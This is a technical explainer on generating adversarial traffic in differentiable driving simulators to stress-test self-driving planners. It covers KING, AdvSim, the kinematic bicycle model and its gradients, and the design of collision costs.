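# Backpropagating through differentiable driving simulators to generate adversarial traffic

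## The task: making simulated traffic cause a planner to fail

A self-driving car contains a planner, software that decides where the car drives next and is often a neural network. Developers test planners in simulation before putting them on a road. In a simulator, they can also change how the surrounding vehicles move and rerun the simulation until the planner's car crashes. Researchers call this adversarial scenario generation. One family of methods does it by gradient descent. These methods model each vehicle's motion with differentiable formulas and reduce a simulated drive to one number, which is lower the closer the planner's car came to a crash. They then calculate how to change every steering and acceleration command of the other vehicles to lower that number.

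### Why driving logs hold so few crashes

Recording real traffic and picking out the crashes would yield few examples, because crashes are rare per mile driven. *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary sheet from the road-safety agency NHTSA, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes and 39,254 deaths in the United States in 2024. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives a death rate of 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. Together, these figures imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or roughly one reported crash per 530,000 miles. At that rate, a test fleet of a hundred cars, each covering 10,000 miles a year, would have about two reported crashes a year.

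Instrumented cars record more crashes than police reports do. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) describes the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers fitted cars around Washington, D.C. with cameras and radar and collected data over about 2 million miles of driving. The data included 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, or about one crash every 29,000 miles. This rate is higher than the national one, probably because it includes minor bumps that nobody reports. Even so, there are more than 600 hours of driving per crash.

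Searching a log for scenes that are merely difficult does not help much either. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset paper from the self-driving company Waymo, used an automatic filter for unusual situations that kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data. Human reviewers then cut this to 0.03%. These are "long-tail" scenes, which may not come anywhere near a crash. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, cite this figure as an upper limit on the share of safety-critical interactions, which is a reasonable reading, though the Waymo team was counting long-tail scenes.

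The rarity of safety-critical events makes training harder as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, model a neural network that learns mostly from ordinary driving, with a small share ρ of critical events. On average, only the critical events contribute to the safety-related part of each training update. Averaging over all the data still gives the right update in expectation, but with a variance at least 1/ρ times that of an average over only the critical events. If ρ is one in a million, training on all the data would need about a million times as many samples for the same precision. The result relies on their stated assumption that the size of a sample's contribution is the same whether or not the event is critical, which they think is most plausible early in training. They also warn against training on crashes alone, because the network needs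 near-misses too.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard industry practice for testing planners, in which an expert writes a scene by hand, with one or two vehicles of interest, and a script varies their positions and speeds. These tests cover only the situations the expert thought of, and every planner gets the same scenes, whatever its weaknesses.

### Scenarios, planners and rollouts

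*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a driving scenario by its static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the starting condition of everything that moves, and how those things behave over time. In practice, a scenario is a map plus the position, heading and speed of every vehicle at each of a fixed number of time steps. The planner under test drives one of these vehicles, called the ego vehicle. An adversarial agent is a simulated road user whose movement the search adjusts to make the planner fail.

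Planners vary widely in their inputs. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) attacks AIM-BEV, a neural network that takes a goal location and a 192-by-192-pixel bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down picture of the road and the vehicles on it. The network outputs four points that the ego vehicle should pass next, and two simple controllers turn these into throttle and steering.

A rollout is one run of the simulation from the first time step to the last. At each step of a closed-loop rollout, the simulator generates the planner's input from the current positions, the planner computes a response, the adversarial agents receive their steering and acceleration, and a motion model moves all the vehicles forward. The next step starts from the new positions, so the ego vehicle can brake or swerve when another car cuts in. In open loop, it can't react. AdvSim's test, for example, gives the driving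 system one second of laser-scanner data and runs the resulting five-second plan against the other vehicles without letting the system revise it.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. Seyam and colleagues retrained the DiffusionDrive planner on scenes in which the other car was not aimed at any particular planner. Its collision rate fell from 1.67% to 0.63% on an open-loop test but rose from 37.5% to 38.8% on a closed-loop test. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests use different scenes, and the training scenes came from the same generator as the open-loop test. Still, it is a good reason to distrust an open-loop improvement on its own.

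Usually only a few of the vehicles in a rollout are adversarial. The setup in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) is typical. An independent planner drives the ego vehicle, a generative model moves one adversary, a rule-based car-following formula moves the background cars, and all non-vehicles replay their recorded motion.

### The search as an optimization problem

Let θ be the list of all controls, meaning the steering and the acceleration of each of N adversarial agents at each of T time steps. A rollout turns θ into a scenario S(θ), and a collision cost C turns the scenario into a single number, low when the ego vehicle and an agent come close. The task is then

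θ* = argmin C(S(θ)), taken over all θ.

Finding simulated traffic that makes a planner fail is one case of a more general problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formulates it for any system in any environment as choosing a sequence of disturbances x that minimizes a cost c(x), where x counts as a failure if c(x) is below a threshold ε. According to the survey, a common cost for collision avoidance is the miss distance, which is the distance between two vehicles at their closest approach.

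Minimizing the miss distance alone could produce unrealistic solutions, such as a car crossing a lawn to reach its target. KING therefore adds penalties for agents that leave the road or come too close to each other, and a search succeeds only if the ego vehicle crashes while the agents obey both rules.

Even a short drive has many unknowns. KING's rollouts last 20 seconds at four steps per second, so T is 80. The largest setting has four agents with two controls each, which gives 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 unknowns. Even if each control could take only three values (left, straight or right; brake, coast or accelerate), there would be about 10³⁰⁵ combinations, far too many to try. The controls also cannot be tuned one at a time, because a turn of the wheel at step 10 shifts the car's position at every later step.

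### Searching with and without gradients

A simple way to search is to change θ, run the simulator, and keep the change if the cost went down. More sophisticated methods generate new candidates from the best previous ones, or fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next candidate. All of these methods need only black-box access, meaning the ability to run the planner and observe the outcome, so they work with any simulator and any planner. However, each run provides only one number to guide the search over 640 unknowns.

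The gradient of the cost is a list of 640 numbers, one slope for each control. If the slope for agent 2's steering at step 30 is −4, raising that steering value by 0.01 lowers the cost by about 0.04. Gradient descent moves every control a small distance against its slope, runs the simulation again, computes new slopes, and repeats. Each update changes θ to θ − η∇C(θ), where η is the step size.

Backpropagation computes the slopes efficiently. Suppose the ego vehicle and agent 2 pass within three meters of each other at step 50. That distance depends on agent 2's position at step 50, which depends on its position, heading and speed at step 49, and so on back to the steering value at step 30. Each link in this chain has a derivative, and multiplying the derivatives gives the effect of the steering value on the distance. Working backward from the cost lets the computer reuse partial products,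 so a single backward pass yields all 640 slopes.

Without backpropagation, computing the same gradient would take 641 runs of the simulation, one with the original controls and one with each control nudged in turn. An iteration of random search with four agents took Hanselmann and colleagues about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. If each run took that long, one gradient would take around 16 minutes, but they allowed only three minutes for attacking a whole scenario. An iteration with backpropagation took them about two seconds.

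Gradient-based search needs derivatives for each step of the computation, which many simulators and planners do not provide. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to the current θ, so the search can get stuck where every small change makes the attack less effective, even though a quite different maneuver would cause a crash.

### From AdvSim to KING

Searching over vehicle controls goes back to AdvSim, which used no gradients from the simulator. Earlier work had mostly varied coarser properties, such as another car's route or its starting position and speed. Wang and colleagues instead described an agent's path with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple model that turns controls into position, heading and speed and rules out sideways motion. They searched over the acceleration and the change in the path's curvature at each time step, plus a limited shift of the starting state.

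The procedure starts from a recorded scene and picks a vehicle near the ego vehicle. It samples 200,000 possible paths for this vehicle and discards any that leave the road, hit another road user, or hit the route the ego vehicle's human driver took in the recording. In each step of the search, an algorithm proposes a set of controls, the bicycle model unrolls them into a path, and the program replaces that path with the nearest remaining one. A laser-scanner simulator then redraws the sensor data, the driving system plans from that data, and the algorithm receives a score for the plan. Since the remaining paths never touch the human driver's route, that route stays safe in every scene the search produces.

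Wang and colleagues generated more than 4,000 scenes this way. Averaged across four driving systems, the share of scenes in which the plan led to a collision within five seconds rose from about 14% to 33%. They also compared search algorithms on one system, P3, which collided in 8.5% of the original scenes. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results, raised this to 28.5% with 75 runs per scene, and a genetic algorithm raised it to 23.3% with 1,600. Two methods that estimate a gradient by comparing runs reached 19.1% and 14.6%. The researchers attribute these differences to a small search space and an objective that does not vary smoothly with the controls.

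This result concerns gradients estimated from the outcomes of whole runs, where any jump in the planner's output affects the estimate. It may not apply to backpropagation through a motion model, which computes gradients from the model's formulas. AdvSim also became less effective with more adversarial vehicles. The plan led to a collision in 33.5% of scenes with two adversaries, but in only 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suspect that their finite list of approved paths made joint maneuvers hard to find. Having a gradient for every control should help most in larger search spaces like this.

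KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues, keeps the earlier search space but searches it with gradients. It replaces the true dynamics of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with the bicycle model and backpropagates the collision cost through that model to the controls. In their project summary, the team attributes the earlier reliance on black-box search to simulators and planners that have no usable derivatives. KING is based on the idea that the motion model's derivatives are enough to guide the search. STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues published the same year, also uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the internal variables of a learned traffic model instead of the agents' controls. In later work, Seyam and colleagues optimize controls directly, as KING does, adjusting the acceleration and steering of a single adversary at every time step.

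### What the scenarios are for

Developers use generated scenarios to find failures they can study and fix. A scenario paired with a safe way to avoid the failure can also serve as a training example. AdvSim did both. After retraining on generated scenes, P3 collided in 17.7% of adversarial scenes, down from 32.0%. Retraining on difficult recorded scenes had already brought the figure to 21.1%, so much of the gain did not need generated scenes.

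A generated scenario does not show how often the failure would happen on a real road. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two need a model p(x) of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. KING's cost function has no such term, so a bizarre but drivable maneuver scores as well as a common one. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their scenarios are likely to occur often in daily traffic. KING found a valid collision in 82.5% of its starting scenarios, but this attack success rate depends on both the search and the planner and cannot be converted into crashes per mile.

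The search could favor likelier behavior, but this involves a tradeoff. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that optimizing only for failure can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism can leave the attack too weak to cause a failure. Overestimating the chance of dangerous behavior also matters for training because, as Liu and Feng point out, it may make a planner drive too cautiously.

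A gradient-based search needs a differentiable motion model and a cost whose gradient leads toward a collision. Its designer then chooses how much of the simulation loop to backpropagate through. The search itself can stall. Before retraining the planner on any collisions the search finds, the designer needs to check whether they are realistic and whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them.

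## Backpropagating through a vehicle motion model

KING and AdvSim both move their adversarial agents with the kinematic bicycle model. It treats a car as a bicycle, with one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel that doesn't, and it assumes that neither wheel slides sideways.

### One step of the model

Four numbers describe the vehicle at step t: its position xₜ and yₜ, its heading ψₜ and its speed vₜ. The controls are the acceleration aₜ and the angle δₜ between the front wheel and the body. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) uses one of the simplest versions, which tracks the center of the rear axle. With a wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and a time step Δt, it computes

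xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos ψₜ · Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin ψₜ · Δt

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + (vₜ / L) tan δₜ · Δt

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ · Δt

Each step moves the car along its old heading at its old speed, so the new heading and speed affect its position only in the next step. A stationary car cannot turn, because the heading changes in proportion to the speed.

Other versions differ in small ways that affect the gradient. KING's version tracks a point between the axles, which moves slightly to one side of the heading whenever the front wheel turns. Waymo's driving simulator, *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), uses path curvature as a control instead of the wheel angle. It also adds ½aₜΔt² to the distance covered in a step, so an acceleration changes the vehicle's position in that same step.

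### From the cost back to the controls

Suppose the collision cost C depends on where an adversarial agent is at step t. Write s for the four numbers of its state and u for its two controls. The slope of the cost with respect to the controls at an earlier step k is

∂C/∂uₖ = ∂C/∂sₜ · ∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁ · … · ∂sₖ₊₂/∂sₖ₊₁ · ∂sₖ₊₁/∂uₖ

The last factor is the derivative of the next state with respect to the controls. Each middle factor is a four-by-four matrix of derivatives, found by differentiating the equations above. If the cost depends on several steps, the gradient is the sum of their contributions.

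The backward pass carries four slopes from step to step. Let Xₜ, Yₜ, Hₜ and Vₜ be the slopes of the cost with respect to x, y, heading and speed at step t, counting all the consequences from then on. Starting from the last step and working backward,

Xₜ = Xₜ₊₁ + ∂C/∂xₜ

Yₜ = Yₜ₊₁ + ∂C/∂yₜ

Hₜ = Hₜ₊₁ + vₜΔt (Yₜ₊₁ cos ψₜ − Xₜ₊₁ sin ψₜ) + ∂C/∂ψₜ

Vₜ = Vₜ₊₁ + Δt (Xₜ₊₁ cos ψₜ + Yₜ₊₁ sin ψₜ + Hₜ₊₁ tan δₜ / L) + ∂C/∂vₜ

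Here the ∂C terms are the direct effects of step t on the cost, and they are zero wherever the cost ignores that quantity. The slopes for the controls follow from

∂C/∂aₜ = Δt · Vₜ₊₁

∂C/∂δₜ = vₜΔt / (L cos² δₜ) · Hₜ₊₁

Automatic differentiation makes it unnecessary to write these lines by hand. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, describes how the software records the operations of the forward run on a "tape" and then goes through it in reverse. Frameworks such as JAX and PyTorch can compile this backward pass so that it runs quickly.

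Each backward step adds a term to the gradient from the step after it without scaling that gradient. If speeds stay bounded, the gradients therefore grow at most with the square of the number of steps, and they don't explode or vanish as they can in a deep neural network. This derivation holds the ego vehicle's path fixed, but the planner also reacts to the adversarial agents. Hanselmann and colleagues call the gradient route through that reaction the indirect path, and they saw exploding gradients in the experiment that included it.

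### A worked example

Suppose a car with a 2.5 m wheelbase drives straight at 10 m/s, and we simulate eight steps of 0.25 s. The car covers 2.5 m per step. For small angles, tan δ is about δ and cos ψ is about 1. The heading then changes by (10 / 2.5) × 0.25 = 1 radian per radian of steering in one step.

Let the cost be the sideways position after the eighth step, so Y₈ = 1 and H₈ = 0. Each step backward adds 2.5 to H, which gives H₁ = 17.5 at the first step. This is also the slope for the first steering command, because that command turns the car, which then drives 17.5 m in the new direction during the remaining seven steps. The same calculation for the forward position gives the effect of acceleration.

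| Step | Final sideways position, m per radian of steering | Final forward position, m per m/s² of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has zeros because each step updates the position before the heading and speed. In KING's version, the last steering command would still move the car 1.25 m per radian if the tracked point were midway between the axles. In Waymax's version, the last acceleration would move it 0.03 m per m/s².

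Early steering affects the car's later position much more than late steering does. One degree of steering in the first quarter-second moves the car 31 cm sideways two seconds later, while one degree in the seventh quarter-second moves it 4 cm by the same point. The imbalance is larger if the cost averages over all steps, as KING's does, because an early turn also shifts all the positions in between. If every step's sideways position counts equally, the slope for the first command is 28 times the slope for the seventh, instead of 7 times. Over KING's 80 steps at 10 m/s, one degree of steering at the start would displace the car by 3.4 m, about the width of a lane. Small updates to the early controls can therefore shift the whole later path, and the search has to correct it with the later controls.

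The table also shows why steering and acceleration need different scaling. The slope for steering is v²/L = 40 times the slope for acceleration, only because a radian is a very large steering angle and 1 m/s² is a gentle acceleration. Suppose the cost falls by 1 for every meter the car moves toward its target, sideways or forward, and the step size is 0.01. Plain gradient descent would change the first steering command by 0.175 radians, or 10 degrees, and move the car 3 m sideways. It would change the first acceleration by only 0.004 m/s² and move the car 2 mm forward, so the search would find only swerves.

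One remedy is to express both controls as fractions of their range. If full steering is 0.6 radians and full acceleration 6 m/s², the slopes become 10.5 m and 2.6 m, a ratio of 4 instead of 40. KING uses a scale from −1 to 1 for the ego vehicle's steering and throttle. It also uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each control's update by the typical size of that control's recent gradients. In the first update, Adam moves every control with a nonzero slope by about the same amount, 0.005 in KING's case. The size of the updates therefore no longer depends on the controls' units, and early steps no longer get larger updates, although an early change still moves the car further than a late one.

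The ratio v²/L depends on speed, so no fixed scale suits every vehicle. The rule-based driver that produces KING's starting traffic aims for 4 m/s by default, which gives a ratio of 6.4.

### Where the model needs softening

The bicycle equations are smooth, but a usable simulator adds rules, some of which block the gradient. The most common one stops a braking car from rolling backward. A simple implementation sets the new speed to zero whenever vₜ + aₜΔt is negative. The new speed then doesn't depend on the acceleration or the previous speed, so both derivatives are zero. Earlier commands can still change where the car stopped, but the gradient contains no information about how to get it moving again.

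KING's borrowed motion model had this hard limit. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for KING*, report that it zeroed the gradients through the indirect path at every step where the throttle command would have made the speed negative. This matters there because a planner that brakes for an adversarial agent will often bring the ego vehicle to a stop. They replaced the limit with a softplus function,

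softplus(v) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βv)),

with the shape parameter β set to 7, which they found accurate enough. At 1 m/s the softplus changes the speed by about 0.0001 m/s. At exactly zero it returns 0.1 m/s, and the derivative there is 0.5 instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Setting β = 7 in the softplus is a compromise between letting gradient through and keeping stopped cars still. If braking would take the speed to −0.25 m/s, about 15% of the gradient gets through. If it would take the speed to −1 m/s, as when a stationary car brakes at 4 m/s² for one of KING's steps, less than 0.1% does. A smaller β would let more through, but stopped cars would creep more. With β = 7, a car with zero acceleration already speeds up from rest to 0.16 m/s in two steps and to about 0.6 m/s in 80. The softplus also doesn't help with steering a stopped car, because the steering gradient has speed as a factor, so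 the search has to get the car moving before it can steer it.

More detailed vehicle models have more of these flat spots. *Beyond Planning* (2026) trains a driving controller through a model of the car's response to its commands. That model has a floor on speed, a dead band in which a small command does nothing, a limit on how fast commands can change, and clipping of the commands themselves. According to the paper, zero gradients at standstill and in the dead band would stop the learning exactly where the vehicle starts moving and stops, so its model lets gradients through in both places. The paper also compares the resulting gradients with finite differences, meaning the change in output after a small nudge to each input. This check is worth doing for any such model. In the example above, a nudge of 0.01 radians to the first steering command should move the final position by 17.5 cm.

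Simulators also contain yes-or-no conditions and choices among options. *PRISMA* (2026), a method for generating artificial recordings of car trips, replaces each condition with a sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) and each choice with a softmax (a weighted mixture), as is standard. It then fits the simulation to each recorded trip by gradient descent. Hanselmann and colleagues similarly replaced hard clipping with soft versions in the steering and throttle controllers of KING's ego vehicle.

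### Recovering controls from recorded drives

KING starts from simulated traffic in which a rule-based driver controls every adversarial agent, so all of the agents' controls are known when the search begins. Recordings of real traffic contain positions but not the steering or pedal inputs of other people's cars, so a search that starts from a recording must first find controls that reproduce it.

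The obvious way to recover a vehicle's controls from its recorded positions is to run the bicycle model in reverse. The distance between two consecutive positions gives the speed, and the direction from one to the next gives the heading. The change in speed gives the acceleration, and the change in heading divided by the distance covered gives the curvature. Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used an invertible bicycle model this way in *ReGentS*, which extends KING to real traffic. They note that errors in the recorded data can make the recovered controls noisy, and leave the problem to future work.

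The noise can be large. If a recording has ten positions per second and one is off by 5 cm in the direction of travel, differencing the positions twice gives errors of 5, −10 and 5 m/s² in three consecutive accelerations. Curvature is also noisy at low speed, because the calculation divides the change in heading by the distance covered. A car moving at 0.2 m/s whose recorded heading jitters by 0.01 radians between samples appears to be turning with a radius of 2 m.

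Even so, the recovered controls can reproduce the path closely. Fu and colleagues recovered controls from recordings of Waymo's own cars and replayed them through Waymax's bicycle model. The simulated cars ended up an average of 0.04 m from the recorded positions. They had found that the direction of the recorded velocity gave better curvatures than the recorded heading. Moving the car directly from one recorded position to the next matched the log exactly, but 4.33% of those drives contained at least one step that exceeded Waymax's limits on acceleration or curvature. These figures are for the car that made the recording, which probably measures its own position more precisely than the positions of the cars around it. A search would turn those surrounding cars into adversaries.

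In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) alter one car's recent path to mislead software that predicts where traffic will go. Their data comes from nuScenes, a collection of urban drives that gives positions only twice per second. That is too sparse to estimate acceleration and curvature accurately, so they reconstruct a denser path in two parts.

The first part interpolates linearly between the recorded positions and runs the bicycle model in reverse on the result. This gives poor accelerations, because the speed on the interpolated path is constant within each segment and changes only at the joints. If a car speeds up steadily at 2 m/s², its average speed rises by 1 m/s from one half-second segment to the next. With ten points per second, the computed acceleration is 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second at each joint and zero in between.

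The second part therefore uses these controls only as a starting point. It adjusts them by gradient descent through the bicycle model, minimizing the squared distance between the path and the recorded positions plus a penalty meant to keep heading, speed, acceleration and curvature within physical ranges. Five steps of Adam were enough. The penalty formula in the AdvDO appendix is puzzling because it rises steadily from below the lower limit to above the upper one, so minimizing it would push every quantity downward. The code may well differ. During the attack, Cao and colleagues also apply hard limits to the controls after each update, which alone would keep the curvature in range.

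The source of those limits can greatly affect the results. Cao and colleagues criticize an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues for taking its limits from dataset statistics. In nuScenes the largest acceleration is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Between 9% and 14% of the paths from the earlier attack broke the physical limit on curvature. When Cao and colleagues reran the attack with realistic bounds, placed on curvature instead of the rate of turning, the violations disappeared and the attack lost most of its effect. Against the predictor AgentFormer, the average error was 1.83 m without an attack, 2.34 m with the original limits and 1.88 m with the corrected ones, so loose limits had caused about nine-tenths of the increase.

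I don't think this rules out taking limits from data, because Waymax's limits come from data too. Fu and colleagues fitted the bicycle model to the recording car's path and rounded up the largest values, which gave limits of 6 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 per meter for curvature, a turning radius of 3.3 m. Both values are reasonable for a car in a parking lot, but the curvature limit is the same at every speed. At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.3 needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ = 30 m/s², about three times what ordinary tires can hold on dry road. The bicycle model doesn't include friction, so a search also needs a limit on v²κ. Even a path within all three limits may be one that no driver would choose.

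### A proxy model or one differentiable simulator

KING runs a bicycle model alongside CARLA as a proxy because CARLA doesn't return derivatives. The model's code and parameters come from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), where the researchers recorded 2,400 frames of a CARLA car responding to random controls. They then used gradient descent to fit the distances to the two axles, the mapping from steering command to wheel angle, and the mapping from throttle and brake to acceleration. The proxy runs at 4 steps per second, while CARLA runs at 20.

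A proxy lets the search use gradients with almost any simulator, and the gradients only have to point in roughly the right direction. When KING attacks TransFuser, a driving system that uses camera and laser-scanner data, it renders the sensor data with CARLA's graphics engine but gets its gradients from the bicycle model. However, the proxy's motion can differ from the simulator's. If the proxy's heading is off by one degree, the car's position is off by 35 cm after 20 m, which can be enough to turn a sideswipe into a near miss.

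Yin and colleagues avoid the second simulation by running everything in Waymax. It is written in JAX, so the motion of all vehicles, the planner and the cost can form a single program that JAX differentiates. They argue that this is simpler and removes inconsistencies between the two simulators. Waymax is also fast. Fu and colleagues found that moving up to 128 road users forward by one step took about half a millisecond on a single graphics card. However, Waymax also moves its cars with a bicycle model, so their motion is no closer to a real car's than the proxy's was, and collisions can no longer be checked against CARLA's more detailed physics.

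Some outputs of a differentiable simulator also lack useful derivatives. Waymax's collision and off-road checks return only yes or no, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Yin and colleagues had to write most of their components from scratch, including the code that draws the planner's top-down input, and they rebuilt the map of drivable areas from road boundaries because the dataset didn't include one.

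Fu and colleagues left gradient-based methods to future work, but others have since used Waymax's gradients successfully. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) uses them to drive the ego vehicle. The planner simulates several short futures, backpropagates a loss through the simulated motion to its own actions, and improves those actions before executing them. For collisions and off-road events, it backpropagates through a small neural network trained to estimate their likelihood instead of through the yes-or-no check. A nine-second drive takes 4.1 seconds to process on one graphics card. An adversarial search uses the same derivatives to cause collisions instead of avoiding them.

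Few other differentiable simulators model driving at this level of detail. In 2023 Fu and colleagues listed TorchDriveSim as the only other public driving simulator with differentiable simulation. Differentiable simulators of traffic flow are more common. *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) reviews several, including one from 2025 based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car in front. Backpropagating through this formula could make a lead car brake when it is most dangerous, but it could not make a car cut in, because the formula has no steering angle.

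## Designing a collision cost that gives useful gradients

A simulator can detect a crash by testing at every step whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap. The test returns 0 both for an agent that misses the ego vehicle by 12 m and for one that misses by 5 cm, and moving either agent by a centimeter does not change the result. The derivative is zero everywhere except at first contact, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative. The searches start from scenarios without a crash, so with this cost every gradient would be zero and the controls would never change. A usable cost has to fall gradually as an agent gets closer to hitting the ego vehicle.

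### The distance between two boxes

Simulators usually represent a vehicle by its bounding box, a rectangle seen from above. The standard replacement for a yes-or-no collision test is the distance d between the closest points of two boxes, which reaches zero when they touch. Hanselmann and colleagues measure the distance from every corner of each box to every edge of the other and take the smallest of the 32 results. This works because two separate rectangles always have a closest pair of points that includes a corner.

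Let p be the agent's closest point to the ego vehicle, n = (n₁, n₂) the unit vector that points to p from the closest point on the ego vehicle, and r = (r₁, r₂) the vector to p from the agent's reference point, such as the center of its rear axle. Then

∂d/∂x = n₁

∂d/∂y = n₂

∂d/∂ψ = r₁n₂ − r₂n₁

The backward pass through the bicycle model starts from these derivatives. The two position derivatives form a vector of length 1 at any distance, so the gradient pulls an agent 40 m away as strongly as one 4 m away. With squared distance, the pull would be ten times as strong at 40 m as at 4 m and would shrink to almost nothing just before contact.

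Measuring between the cars' centers would be simpler, but it ignores their shape. Two cars that are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide touch at a center distance of 4.5 m nose to tail and 1.8 m side by side, so no single value means contact. One compromise is to cover each car with discs. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021), which introduced STRIVE, does this in its collision penalties. Five discs of about 1 m radius cover such a car and stick out by about 10 cm at the sides, but by more than half a meter at each end. *Learning from Risk* (2025) uses the distance from the center of one car's front bumper to the center of the other's rear bumper. This gives a steady gradient, but only toward rear-end collisions.

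When two cars drive exactly parallel, all the points on their facing sides are equally close, and the slope of the box distance with respect to the agent's heading changes sign. Suppose the agent's front corners are 3.5 m ahead of its rear axle and its rear corners are 1 m behind it. If the agent turns slightly toward the ego vehicle, a front corner becomes the closest point, and turning further closes the gap by 3.5 m per radian. If it turns slightly away, a rear corner becomes the closest point, and turning further away closes the gap by 1 m per radian. At 10 m/s the sign change has little effect over a whole rollout, because turning away also moves the car 2.5 m per radian further from the ego vehicle in each quarter-second. At walking speed it could mislead the search.

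Roboticists have closely studied gradients for contact between flat surfaces, since robots often touch them. Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, replace the hard constraints of a geometric optimization problem with a logarithmic barrier when they compute its derivatives, which rounds off sharp corners by an adjustable amount. Montaut, Le Lidec and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Collision Detection*, get derivatives for any pair of convex shapes in a few microseconds by averaging over random perturbations. According to *Novel Algorithms for Smoothly Differentiable and Efficiently Vectorizable Contact Manifold Construction* (2026), these random estimates vary widely when flat faces are parallel, which is where they are needed most. KING uses the plain minimum without smoothing and still finds collisions in most scenarios.

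### KING's three terms

To the distance from the ego vehicle, KING adds its penalties for agents that come too close to each other or leave the road. It minimizes

C = φ_ego + λ φ_adv + γ φ_road

where λ and γ are fixed weights. The attraction term is

φ_ego = minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ d(ego, i, t),

the distance between the ego vehicle and agent i, averaged over the rollout, for whichever agent has the lowest average. Hanselmann and colleagues attract only this one agent, to discourage scenarios in which several cars abandon their routes to hit the ego vehicle.

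The repulsion term keeps the adversarial agents apart:

φ_adv = −min(D, τ), with τ = 1.25 m,

where D is the smallest distance between any two adversarial agents at any step. Beyond 1.25 m the term is constant and has no gradient. Below that, it acts only on the closest pair and only at their closest step.

The road term is

φ_road = (1/T) Σ G(c), summed over all steps, all agents and the four corners c of each agent's box.

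Hanselmann and colleagues compute G by blurring a map, which is 1 off the road and 0 on it, with a Gaussian whose variance they give as 1 m. If the Gaussian has a total weight of 1 and the road edge is straight, G is 0.5 at the edge, 0.31 half a meter inside it and 0.02 two meters inside.

Hanselmann and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each number of agents. With four agents, λ is 3 and γ is 20. With two, they are 5 and 23, and with one, λ is 0 because there is no other agent to repel. These weights make the penalties stronger than the attraction when agents get too close to each other or to the road edge. Moving an agent's whole path 10 cm closer to the ego vehicle lowers the four-agent cost by at most 0.1, while widening a dangerously small gap between two agents by 10 cm lowers it by 0.3. Under the same assumptions about the blur, a corner half a meter from the road edge produces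 a push about seven times as strong as the attraction at that step. The push and the attraction balance at about 2 m from the edge. Three meters beyond the edge, the push has almost vanished, so the term is much better at keeping cars on the road than at bringing them back.

Hanselmann and colleagues tested what each penalty contributes by removing it and attacking the same planner in 80 scenarios with four agents.

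| Terms in the cost | Attack success rate | Seconds per iteration | Seconds until half the scenarios had a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 78.75% | 2.03 | 6.40 |
| Without the road term | 66.25% | 1.59 | 6.94 |
| Without the repulsion term | 57.50% | 2.03 | 10.21 |
| Attraction only | 60.00% | 1.59 | 7.08 |

Adding both penalties to the attraction yielded 15 more successful scenarios. Adding only the repulsion yielded five more, and adding only the road term yielded two fewer. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute that loss to computing time, since the road term cuts the number of iterations that fit into three minutes from about 113 to 89, but a difference of two scenarios in 80 could also be chance. The penalties probably do work better together, plausibly because pushing every car away from the road edge leaves them less room, so they run into each other more often unless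 the repulsion keeps them apart.

The cost has no term for staying in lane, and Hanselmann and colleagues show agents that drift into oncoming lanes or change lanes for no reason without ever meeting the ego vehicle. Adam may be partly responsible, because it makes nearly full-size updates even for an agent that receives only a small gradient from a distant road edge. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest penalizing distance from the lane center, but expect this to produce fewer critical scenarios and less variety.

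### Which agent, and which moment?

KING averages each agent's distance to the ego vehicle over the whole rollout, but a crash requires only one moment of contact. Suppose agent A crosses the ego vehicle's path and is 12, 8, 4, 8 and 12 m away over five steps, while agent B drives two lanes over and is always 7 m away. A's average distance is 8.8 m and B's is 7 m, so KING's cost pulls B toward the ego vehicle. A cost based on the closest approach would pull A instead, because A comes within 4 m while B stays 7 m away.

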